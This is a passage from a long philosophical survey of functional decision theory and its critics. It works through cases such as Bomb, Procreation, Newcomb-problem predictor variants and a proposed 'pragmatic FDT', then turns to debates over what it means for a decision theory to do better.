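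One can reject Guaranteed Payoffs and still take Right in Bomb. The hitchhiker who pays has already benefited from being someone who pays, since he is alive, but the agent facing the bomb has gained nothing from its policy. Gauthier later required that carrying out a plan leave people better off than if they had never adopted it, which means the hitchhiker should pay and the agent should take Right. Bomb is therefore a harder case for FDT than the hitchhiker case, although FDT applies the same reasoning to both.

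### Replies that accept the case

Abram Demski, who defends FDT and commented on a draft of the *Critique*, argues that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to be in it. Demski calls this the problem's "construction" and judges agents by how they fare across every situation it can produce. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's error rate, so it includes the cases in which an agent disposed to take Left finds no bomb there. If MacAskill had said only that Left holds a bomb and Right costs $100, FDT would also recommend Right. CDT and EDT treat the two descriptions as the same problem.

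This reply gives FDT's advice a clear rationale without altering the case. But it depends on judging choices by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb, and MacAskill denies that we should judge them that way. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who complains about a good bet after losing it, and another commenter compares it to the passengers of a plane that crashed. Those people chose before they knew the outcome, whereas the agent in Bomb still has a choice to make, like a passenger with a parachute on a failing plane. A defender of FDT can answer that willingness to take Right makes a bomb more likely, while willingness to use a parachute doesn't make planes more likely to fail. That is true, but the agent in Bomb is choosing after the bomb has been placed and seen.

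*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* gives a different reason to take Left. It describes someone who has made a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. On seeing the bomb, this person weeps and reaches for Right, but finally takes Left out of loyalty to their past self. The post doesn't claim that this act is rational, so it concedes most of MacAskill's objection.

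### Replies that change the case

Wei Dai asked in a comment on the *Critique* what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb in Left, it takes Left, and the predictor leaves Left empty. A real agent that then finds a bomb in Left knows the predictor has made a mistake. The agent's response to a bomb plays no part in the prediction, so UDT recommends taking Right, and on this reading Bomb is not a counterexample.

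If the simulated agent sees a bomb, an agent that sees one cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If its policy is to take Left, it is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times. Taking Left in the simulation hurts nobody and saves the real agent $100.

Wei Dai noticed that this defence works only if the simulated agent cares about the real one. An agent that cares only about itself, whether it is simulated or real, will reason that its choice doesn't matter if it is simulated and that Left will kill it if it is real, so it takes Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Humans are plausibly selfish in this way, and Wei Dai concluded that Bomb counts against applying UDT to them. A commenter objected that even a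 selfish person would have wanted to commit to Left beforehand. Wei Dai replied that such a person could say they had made no commitment and that Right was now rational. Wei Dai did not know how to answer that argument.

Critics can also build the case without a simulation. In *Reframing*'s version, Bomb*, the predictor uses an unspecified method to forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100. FDT still recommends Left. The policy "take Left unless there is a bomb in it" does not help, because the predictor would foresee that the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb, and would put one in Left.

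Another commenter on the *Critique* thought that an agent in this position has more likely been misinformed about the predictor, and should take Right. FDT's formula supports this. Suppose the agent values its life at $10 million and initially thought there was more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that Left would contain a bomb whatever its policy was. A policy of taking Left then costs more than $100 on average, so FDT recommends Right. Hardly anyone could trust a dead stranger's accuracy enough to put the chance lower than that, so FDT would not recommend Left to a real person. But MacAskill stipulates that the agent knows the error rate, and a theory of rational choice should handle that case too.

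In July 2026 a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT compared Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, just as the predictor can place a bomb. The company can pay $100 to recover the data, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss, which corresponds to taking Left. Refusal also hurts the extortionist, for example by wasting his effort and drawing police attention, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that never pays will almost never be attacked, and its policy is still a good one even if a rare attack causes a large loss.

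The company's payoffs match those of the agent in Bomb, so anyone who would refuse to pay purely because refusing is the better policy should also take Left. The comparison also explains why a predictor might behave as MacAskill's does. But people may approve of defying an extortionist because he deserves it or because it discourages others. The agent in Bomb has neither reason, because the predictor is dead, nobody else exists, and nobody profits from the $100.

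### Smaller stakes

Bomb is persuasive partly because burning to death is horrifying. One commenter on the *Critique* observed that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of the same death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. An agent that sees the fine in Left still loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. FDT's advice no longer sounds insane in this version, though it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

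A reader of Schwarz's post on FDT proposed an everyday case, and Schwarz worked out the details in reply. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that, before paying, she worked out what FDT would recommend he do if she made this request. If FDT had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid him only $10.

FDT tells Fred to hand over the $9, because that leaves him with $11, while an agent who would keep the money would probably have received only $10. If Alice is equally accurate about people who would hand over the money and people who would keep it, and asks for nothing back when she has paid only $10, handing over the $9 is the better policy when she is right more than about 91% of the time. The reader thought it made no sense for Fred to reason as if he might have had less, since he has made no promise and the $20 is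 already in his wallet.

Fred's case is less extreme than Bomb. It is also less favourable to FDT than the hitchhiker case, where being rescued makes gratitude seem appropriate. Fred benefits from his policy, since $11 is more than $10, so someone who finds it absurd to give Alice the money cannot explain that reaction by saying the policy has brought him nothing.

### Existing on condition of losing a leg

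In 2023 Heighn, a defender of FDT, debated the theory online with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then writing as omnizoid. The exchange began with a blackmailer who almost never threatens people who would refuse. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defended refusing the blackmailer, then defended taking Left in Bomb.

Bentham's Bulldog replied with a case in which, as Heighn restated it, a nearly perfect predictor creates only people who she expects will cut off their own legs. People would rather exist with legs than without them, but would prefer either to not existing. Under FDT, the people she creates should cut off their legs. Bentham's Bulldog considered this plainly irrational, since it harms them and benefits nobody.

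In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn answered that a person's decision procedure makes this decision twice, first in the predictor's head, where deciding to keep one's legs prevents one's creation. Heighn also argued that asking what sort of agent to be is no different from asking what to do. An agent can do something only if it has a decision procedure that does it, so cutting off one's legs is wise if and only if it is wise to be an agent who does so.

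Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra* (2023), replied that people make decisions only after they exist, when nothing they do can affect whether they exist. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, repeated that the predictor had run the procedure earlier. Heighn was using "decision" to mean the output of a procedure, wherever the procedure runs, while Bentham's Bulldog was using it to mean an event in one person's life. Heighn's sense explains how FDT reaches its verdict, but that doesn't give someone who already exists a reason to adopt it.

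Bentham's Bulldog also gave examples meant to show that rational agents don't always end up better off, such as a demon who gives a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. A commenter made the usual objection that such a demon rewards a theory rather than a choice. The example is also consistent with Heighn's claim that doing something is equivalent to being an agent who does it, because the demon pays CDT's followers whatever they do.

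In a June 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog repeated the objection from Bomb and added a new case. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only those who she expects will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no benefit, and her forecasts are 99.9% accurate. Suppose waking up is worth 100 and losing the leg subtracts 10. The expected value of cutting it off is then 0.999 × 90 = 89.91, and that of keeping it is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. FDT therefore recommends cutting it off, and would do so unless losing the leg cancelled about 99.9% or more of the value of waking up.

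This case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a payment that helps nobody. Like the hitchhiker, the sleeper has already received the benefit and pays for it afterwards because the predictor foresaw that they would. But the sleeper has no driver to thank and no promise to keep. If people think the hitchhiker should pay and the sleeper should not, their judgment about the hitchhiker probably depends on gratitude or honesty, so it gives FDT little support. A committed defender of FDT will say both should pay, and Heighn had already accepted the equivalent conclusion about legs.

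The essay also rejects the defence that the agent might be a simulation. It stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, and adds that a selfish agent inside one would care about itself, not the person outside. One reader replied that if agents can tell that they are conscious and the simulation is not, this difference may affect their choices and make the simulation a poor guide to them. Another said that, if simulated, they would still want the real person to do well. Neither reply helps if the predictor runs no simulation, like a blackmailer who relies on notes about her victim.

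### Procreation

Schwarz's Procreation case is more damaging in one respect, because the FDT agent does worse even on average. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather have a miserable life than never have existed. FDT recommends having the child, because if it recommended against it, her father would probably not have had her.

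Suppose that never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 1 and a happy life 10, and that her father did what FDT recommends with probability 0.95. If FDT's output is "have a child", she exists with probability 0.95 and is miserable, for an expected value of 0.95. If its output is "don't", she exists with probability 0.05 and is happy, for an expected value of 0.5. FDT therefore recommends having the child.

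A CDT agent with the same father also exists with probability 0.95, since FDT recommended that he have a child. But she remains childless and happy, so her expected value is 9.5. FDT therefore does worse here whether expected value is calculated before or after the agent is born, whereas in Bomb it does worse only given the agent's observation. Schwarz said in the comments that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such cases.

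Some readers thought the case was impossible. If the agent's father chose misery because his own father had followed FDT, the grandfather must have done the same, and so on back forever. The first ancestor to face the choice would have had no such reason, and if he followed FDT he would have remained childless. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the agent has reason to believe her father faced the same choice.

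If that were the only reply, FDT's defenders could object that Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only when agents' beliefs are accurate. But a single false belief can end the regress. Suppose one ancestor wrongly believed that his father had faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT would have recommended that he have a child. That child's belief about its own father would then be true, and so would the beliefs of later generations.

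### A father who shares the agent's theory

Heighn objected that Procreation punishes agents for following FDT rather than for what they decide. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the agents could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied that following CDT isn't one of the agent's options, because the agent can only choose whether to have a child.

Heighn also offered a mirror-image case in which the father followed CDT, and mistakenly claimed that FDT agents would live happily in it while CDT agents would not exist. A father who follows CDT is unlikely to have a child, whatever theory the child would have followed, so both kinds of agent have the same small chance of existing. Those who do exist remain childless and happy. The table assumes that fathers do what their theory recommends 95% of the time.

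| Father's theory | Agent's theory | Chance that agent exists | Value of agent's life | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | FDT | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| FDT | CDT | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 |
| CDT | FDT | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| CDT | CDT | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

CDT does much better than FDT when the father follows FDT, and the two do equally well when he follows CDT. In Heighn's revised case, Procreation*, the father followed the same theory as the agent, so we compare the first row with the last. FDT's expected payoff is then 0.95 and CDT's is 0.5. With these values, FDT does better whenever fathers follow their theory's advice more than about 91% of the time.

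The revision measures how families would fare if all their members followed one theory, which is a reasonable thing to ask. Sjölander's population-wide score is similar. But Schwarz compared two agents with the same kind of father. No agent can choose her father's theory, so the revised case cannot show that a particular daughter of an FDT father would be better off following FDT herself. Because the revised case is a different problem, FDT's success in it does not cancel its loss in the original.

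Whether the original Procreation problem is unfair depends on whether the father's choice stays fixed when we imagine his daughter choosing differently. If it does, the problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because any daughter of his who remains childless is happy, whatever decision theory she follows. If his choice varies with FDT's output, the problem is unfair, because a CDT daughter can remain childless and still exist, but an FDT daughter who did so would probably never have been born. Heighn's complaint of unfairness therefore relies on the kind of dependence that critics of FDT reject.

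The CDT daughter is a free rider who benefits from her father's adherence to FDT without making the same sacrifice. FDT agents can protect themselves against free riders if they can recognize each other, but a father cannot check what theory an unborn child will follow.

The revised comparison also gives a score of zero to people who never exist. Someone who thinks never existing is no misfortune might compare only the people who are born. In Procreation*, the few CDT agents who are born are happy, and the many FDT agents are miserable.

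CDT agents also do better ex ante in Newcomb's Revenge, without any assumptions about their ancestors. Schwarz thinks this problem is no more unfair than Newcomb's original problem. Defenders of FDT can exclude it because its payoffs depend on what the agent would do in a different problem. They cannot exclude Procreation for that reason, because the father's choice depended on FDT's answer to the same question the daughter now faces.

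## When a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure

FDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem only if the probability that box B is full varies with the output of the agent's decision procedure. Let d be the increase in that probability when the output changes from "two boxes" to "one box". One-boxing is then worth dM − K more than two-boxing, so FDT one-boxes if d is above 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, d could be 0.98 or zero, depending on how she makes her predictions.

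### Three predictors with the same record

Suppose three predictors have each been right about 99% of past players, half of whom took one box. The first simulates each player. The second fills box B for Scots and leaves it empty for the English, because 99% of Scottish players have one-boxed and 99% of English players have two-boxed. This case is adapted from an example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The third tests for a gene carried by 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers, and leaves B empty for carriers. Players cannot tell whether they have the gene.

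If the first predictor's simulation follows the player's procedure, d is 0.98 and an FDT agent one-boxes. The other two predictors use the player's nationality and genes, which the decision procedure does not influence. On the usual reading of FDT, d is zero for both, and an FDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The table assumes that half of each theory's followers are English and that half carry the gene.

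| Predictor | d | FDT's act | FDT's average | CDT's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the player | 0.98 | One box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Goes by nationality | 0 | Both boxes | $501,000 | $501,000 |
| Reads a gene | 0 | Both boxes | $501,000 | $501,000 |

The 99% accuracy describes past players. If FDT agents two-box whatever their nationality, the second predictor will be right about only half of them. The third predictor might be 99% accurate about FDT agents too, if the gene is more closely tied to the choice than nationality is. Nearly all FDT agents would then carry the gene, and they would average $11,000, but CDT agents with the same genes would average the same amount. FDT agents do no better than CDT agents with either predictor.

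MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like the second and third. A predictor might know how the player has behaved before, or might have painted box A in the player's favourite colour. Such methods are enough for a Newcomb problem, because the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. He concludes that FDT would two-box in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. He thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works.

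The nationality example is weaker than the gene example because players know their own nationality but cannot observe the gene. If they also know the predictor's rule, Scottish players know that B is full and English players know that it is empty. As a commenter on the *Critique* pointed out, no English player ever leaves with the million, so even EDT may advise an English player to take both boxes. When the predictor reads the gene, an EDT agent one-boxes, and so should anyone who one-boxes just because one-boxers get rich.

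Abram Demski, who defends FDT, accepts this result. In a reply to MacAskill, Demski suggested that some problems are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT, and that it is not clear one should one-box with such weak predictors. Demski also doubted that d is exactly zero for nationality. Suppose a tenth of Scots, including the player, grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose. If the player's reasoning had come out differently, the other members' reasoning might have too, which might have changed the statistics behind the prediction. The effect may be too small to change the predictor's rule. But one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if it raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so FDT's advice could depend on the fairy tale.

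### Supposing a different output

To find d, an FDT agent supposes in turn that its procedure gives each output, though at least one of these suppositions is mathematically impossible. Schwarz objects that anything follows from an impossible supposition, and also doubts that the agent's revised probabilities would still obey the rules of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but some of that arithmetic logically rules out the output it is supposing, so by the ordinary rules it should give that output a probability of zero.

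He also asks whether an agent that supposes FDT two-boxes in Newcomb's problem may still hold fixed FDT's usual output in other problems. If not, the agent might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post on this difficulty, lists several ways in which 6288 + 1048 might fail to equal 7336. Addition might have an exception for that one pair of numbers or be a different operation, or "1048" might name another number. Supposing that FDT gives a different output is ambiguous in the same way. If FDT has an exception for this one input, an accurate simulation has the exception too, and d is 0.98. If only the name "FDT" refers to something else, the simulation doesn't change and d is zero.

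The post tentatively proposes discarding every hypothetical world in which one can prove a contradiction, which would leave only the world with the output FDT actually gives. But the agent could not then compare outputs to find the better one. A procedure that in fact two-boxes would discard the world in which it one-boxes, so two-boxing would be rated best only because no alternative remained.

Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of how to reason about claims that may be contradictory, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether those claims are contradictory. An FDT agent's task is narrower, because it only needs to know how a predictor's forecast would change.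 People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

The agent could also ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. This is possible to suppose, but it does not help, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. The agent would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently.

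The comparison with mathematicians shows that an agent can reason about its output before knowing it. But the agent would naturally do this by asking what would be likely if a claim about its output turned out to be true. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that this turns FDT into a kind of EDT. An agent that learned that its procedure one-boxes would become 99% confident that it lacked the gene. With this method, d is also 0.98 for the gene reader, and the agent one-boxes.

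Counting only the agent's influence on other algorithms does not solve the problem. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks people for the smoking lesion and makes those who have it both less healthy and more likely to smoke. The algorithm's output is correlated with the agent's, so the agent would abstain from smoking, even though the agent has no more influence over the lesion than it would without the algorithm.

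Demski conceded in 2019 that the best available method for reasoning about uncertain mathematics had so far produced only this evidential kind of supposition. Simplified models, such as one in which the agent considers what it can prove about each of its outputs, did give definite answers in simple cases. The open problem is therefore partly philosophical. Better methods of calculation will not help until someone explains what, other than correlation, makes the simulation but not the gene depend on the agent's output.

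Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar problem. A CDT agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act, yet it compares several. Schwarz denies that this involves anything impossible, because asking what would happen if a player took one box means imagining a possible situation in which her decision procedure also chose one box. Some readers of Bentham's Bulldog's essay answered that CDT still needs to say which possible situation is closest to the real one, or what counts as an intervention, and that these questions have no clear foundation either. That is fair, but we can use experiments to find out what an act causes, and FDT still lacks a comparable method.

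Schwarz instead suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who two-boxes here", which avoids supposing something impossible. This also seems to give FDT's answers for all three predictors, since a simulator would have examined a different kind of agent, while the agent's nationality and genes would have stayed the same. But it does not work for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because if one twin had been a different kind of agent, the other would not have changed with her. Each twin would therefore defect.

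### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

Even if impossible suppositions make sense, applying FDT requires knowing where else the agent's procedure is running, and MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The calculator runs a different algorithm from ours if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm with different notation if it means "positive". Its physical workings are the same in both cases. By the same argument, whether a simulator has run the player's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on how one interprets the simulator's symbols.

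A standard for sameness that allows almost any relabelling creates the opposite problem. Some process in the US economy might then count as running the agent's procedure, and an agent choosing between boxes would have to consider how a different output would change the economy.

Commenters answered that relabelling is harmless. If the simulation prints "deux boîtes" whenever the player would say "two boxes", the player can still work out one from the other. This answer resolves the calculator example but does not rule out the economy. The philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation is stricter, because it requires a system's parts to be connected in the right way and to respond correctly even to inputs that never occur. To meet that standard, the economy would have to contain something close to a simulation of the agent.

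Neither answer covers a predictor who uses a simplified model of the player. Bentham's Bulldog argues that no fact determines what such a model would have predicted if the player's own procedure had given a different output, and that FDT therefore gives no advice even in the standard Newcomb problem. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* who takes FDT seriously thinks that, without a test of when two agents are similar enough, FDT reliably cooperates only with exact copies. An accuracy of 99% means that the model and the player agree 99% of the time, but concluding that they would still agree if the player's output were different requires a further assumption.

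### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill's third objection is that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose some physical condition, like the smoking lesion, tends to make people one-box and also puts money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money instead comes from a person who examines the condition, sees that it will make the player one-box, and fills the box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because the person is making a prediction. But there are many cases in between, such as a person who only half understands what she is doing, so at some point a tiny change in her would reverse FDT's advice.

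FDT's advice need not change in this example. As a commenter on the *Critique* noted, the question is whether the condition depends on the agent's decision. If it does not, examining the condition is like reading a gene, and FDT recommends taking both boxes throughout.

The objection is stronger when the predictor gradually becomes a simulator. Commenters replied that every theory has switching points, but this reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. A traveller who wants the cheaper of two hotels will change her mind when one price rises a cent above the other, but choosing wrongly at that point costs her only a cent. FDT's switch is just as harmless if d rises gradually, since both acts are worth the same when d is 0.001. But if a predictor either runs the agent's algorithm or does not, a trivial change in the predictor makes d jump from zero to 0.98. The expected payoff of one-boxing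 minus that of two-boxing then jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000.

### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026 a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed a version called pragmatic FDT, which does not try to define when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks instead for processes that match its own closely enough to be useful. Two functions f and g match if a reversible translation φ of their inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

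g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

The foreign calculator matches ours because φ keeps each arithmetic problem the same and reverses the sign of its answer. A match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators might respond the same way to a low offer but have nothing else in common.

The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It finds the act that CDT recommends and calculates its expected value.
2. It searches for likely matches between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
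3. For each possible match, it finds the policy with the highest expected value. It assumes that the other process will follow the policy if the match is real, and that only ordinary causal effects count if it is not. It weights the two cases by their probabilities.
4. It adopts the best of these policies if that policy beats CDT's act, and otherwise follows CDT.

The second step uses ordinary ways to judge whether two processes compute the same thing. Exact copies are the easiest case. With less familiar systems, the agent can try many inputs and look for one that produces different outputs. It can also test a predictor's record with randomized trials. If experimenters persuaded randomly chosen players to change how they decide, a simulator's later forecasts would change too, but a gene reader's would not.

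Suppose the agent gives probability r to the predictor being a simulator who is 99% accurate, and 1 − r to her ignoring its procedure. If she ignores it, B is full with probability q whatever the agent does. The expected values are

One-boxing: r × $990,000 + (1 − r) × qM

Two-boxing: r × $11,000 + (1 − r) × (qM + $1,000)

One-boxing yields $980,000 × r − $1,000 more than two-boxing on average, so it is better when r is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. The threshold is the same for a mix of accurate and coin-tossing predictors. An agent that thinks there is a 5% chance of a simulator gains an expected $48,000 by one-boxing. The value of q again makes no difference.

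For a simulator with accuracy p, the condition is

r > K / ((2p − 1)M)

The threshold is 0.5% if the simulator is right only 60% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time but the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is about 10%.

In effect, the agent uses r(2p − 1) as its value for d. This removes the abrupt jump for an agent that is unsure how the predictor works. As the agent finds more evidence of a simulation, r rises gradually, and the agent's choice changes when both acts are worth the same. The proposal also limits the impossible supposition to supposing different outputs for the agent and the matching process, without asking what else would follow if mathematics were different.

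Much still depends on the agent's estimate of r. A rough estimate is usually good enough in Newcomb's problem, where the threshold is low, but not in mechanical blackmail, where the agent should refuse only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it faces a perfect predictor. An agent that knows exactly how a borderline predictor works has no uncertainty for r to measure, but it still has to decide whether the predictor's rough model of it counts as a match for its decision procedure. MacAskill's objection began with this question.

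The fourth step also needs a more careful definition of the value of CDT's act. If the agent calculates this value causally, it values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing even when it is sure it will one-box for a known simulator, so it would fall back on CDT and take both boxes. To get the intended result, the agent must value two-boxing at $11,000, the average payoff for two-boxers.

The proposal's advice about human predictors still leaves much to judgment. It suggests usually two-boxing when the predictor is a perceptive person relying on gut feeling. But with the standard prizes, its formula favours one-boxing even if there is only a 1% chance that her feeling tracks the agent's reasoning with 60% accuracy. If the predictor instead simulates the agent, an agent that can tell whether it is being simulated should one-box in the simulation and two-box in reality, which would earn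 it $1,001,000 if the simulation is otherwise perfect.

Finding matches can be arbitrarily hard, so an agent may miss one and two-box when one-boxing would have paid more. Under the proposal, agents with different abilities will rightly make different choices. Two followers of pragmatic FDT could therefore face the same simulator, with one averaging $990,000 and the other $11,000, because only the first recognized the simulation.

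## What it means for a decision theory to do better

When the predictor is accurate, one-boxers earn far more than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theorists accept this. Defenders of functional decision theory treat it as the main reason to prefer their theory. Their opponents answer that the two groups weren't offered the same amounts, so their earnings don't show who chose better. The two sides disagree about what a decision theory should be good at, and nobody has yet found a measure of success that both accept.

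### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reported that one-boxers taunt two-boxers like him by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because box B was already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had given the same answer in 1978, and Joyce repeated it in 1999 through the character of Rachel.

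The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if an agent should have acquired a disposition to one-box beforehand, one can still ask what is rational for her to do now. Causal decision theorists claim only that two-boxing is rational given her present circumstances.

Lewis did not think his answer should convince one-boxers. He wondered whether they would at least have to admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will fill box B only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Such a predictor is impossible. If EDT called either choice irrational, he would fill the box for people he expected to make that choice, which would make it the better choice by EDT's standard. If EDT were indifferent, he would never fill the box, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000.

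An evidential decision theorist can therefore consistently hold that rational people should expect to be richer than others who face the same choice, and a causal decision theorist can consistently deny it. Lewis called this a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the taunt cannot settle whether CDT is correct.

Defenders of FDT can ask CDT agents why they aren't rich, but FDT sometimes faces the same objection. If the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, for example, FDT recommends two-boxing even if one-boxers average $979,000 more. An EDT agent could then ask an FDT agent why it isn't rich, and the FDT agent would have to reply, much as Lewis did, that the million was never within its control.

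Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can design a problem to reward any bad theory, including the one that always picks the alphabetically first option. They think that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain an isolated success by a theory already known to be flawed. They consider evidential decision theory flawed because it also recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But anyone who uses this explanation against a new theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking is assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

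They also deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards a decision theory. She fills box B for any agent that predictably takes only that box, however it reaches its decision. An agent can choose what it does, they argue, even if it can't choose its decision procedure. On their account, the predictor punishes two-boxers, and CDT agents do badly only because they two-box.

This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't address Lewis's other point, that a two-boxer who changed her mind in front of an empty box would have left with nothing. Success in one problem is also not enough to show that a decision theory is better. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidential decision theorists' riches in Newcomb problems do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalize. For example, it does not extend to XOR blackmail, where EDT agents pay $1,000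 for good news.

### Equal opportunities

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* examines the dispute through a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Their predictor is 90% accurate. Erica argues that anyone who repeated her choice many times would average $900,000, while anyone who repeated Chloe's would average $101,000. Chloe objects that Erica would find a full box much more often. She says a fair comparison must give both of them the same opportunities.

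The table shows the average payoff of each act if B were full as often as it is for one-boxers, and if B were full as often as it is for two-boxers.

| Act | B full 90% of the time, as for one-boxers | B full 10% of the time, as for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree about all four numbers and disagree only about which pair to compare. Erica compares the one-boxer's $900,000 with the two-boxer's $101,000. Chloe compares the two acts within a column, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more.

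Erica then finds a problem with Chloe's method. In another game, a player chooses a black or a white door, and the predictor, now 80% accurate, has put $100 behind the door she expects the player not to choose. Someone who always chooses black averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by choosing white with the money in the same places. The reverse is true for someone who always chooses white, so both choices are wrong by Chloe's method.

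Chloe responds by judging strategies in the state where she is equally likely to choose either door, and calculates an average of $50. Erica points out that the average is still $20 if the predictor can foresee which door Chloe will pick. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-box offer made the same mistake about his average. Chloe eventually concludes that rational people can be recognized by how much wealth they create in the long run, not by how much they have.

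Erica has to restrict her own comparison too. In an earlier round both boxes were transparent, and a player called Fred saw the million and took only the box containing it. Erica and Chloe had found no million in theirs. Both think Fred was foolish to leave $1,000 behind, although he ended up richer than either of them. Erica says his wealth isn't evidence that he was rational, because he had seen something different and so faced a different choice. Gibbard and Harper used this case against one-boxers. It doesn't count against FDT, which recommends what Fred did.

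### Fair problems

Since no theory can do best in every possible problem, Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT. It also excludes penalties for sensible behavior elsewhere, such as a fine on everyone who would pick up a $100 bill rather than a $1 bill. Such a fine is no reason to think people should pick up the $1 bill.

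In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that their informal definition of fairness doesn't handle. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Suppose each player presses one of two buttons and loses $100 for matching the copy. The FDT agent always matches and loses $100, while a CDT agent may press the other button and lose nothing. The problem looks fair by the definition, because the penalty depends only on which button a player presses and is the same for everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless find it intuitively unfair to the FDT agent.

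Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. Both agents then lose $100. Heighn made the same kind of change to Procreation by giving each daughter a father who shared her decision theory. Newcomb's problem needs no such adjustment, because each player already faces a prediction of their own choice. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know a principled way to convert an unfair problem into its counterpart for another theory, or whether a counterpart always exists. They also say they don't yet know what it would formally mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

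Schwarz argues that the definition is tailored to FDT, because the meaning of "depends" determines which problems count as fair. Under an evidential reading, the million depends on the agent's act whenever the two are correlated, so the gene reader's game is fair, and EDT does better in it than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, since the payoff depends partly on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. Only FDT's own notion of dependence makes Newcomb's problem fair and the gene reader's game unfair.

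Schwarz is right that the definition cannot persuade someone who rejects that notion. But under any of its three readings, a problem is unfair if a demon pays people for following a particular theory. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also objects that winning in a class of problems is a weak argument for a theory if one can neither define the class nor explain why it matters.

### No neutral measure

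Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise the two-box offer, has argued that there is no agreed way to tell which decision theory performs better, even in a single problem. He thinks that choosing a measure of performance is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, and that it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory.

Three versions of Newcomb's problem illustrate this. The table gives the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing, with the usual prizes and a predictor that is 99% accurate. In the last column, the player sees that box B is full.

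| How the measure compares acts | Simulator, B unseen | Gene reader, B unseen | Simulator, B seen full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for people with the same evidence who act that way | $979,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
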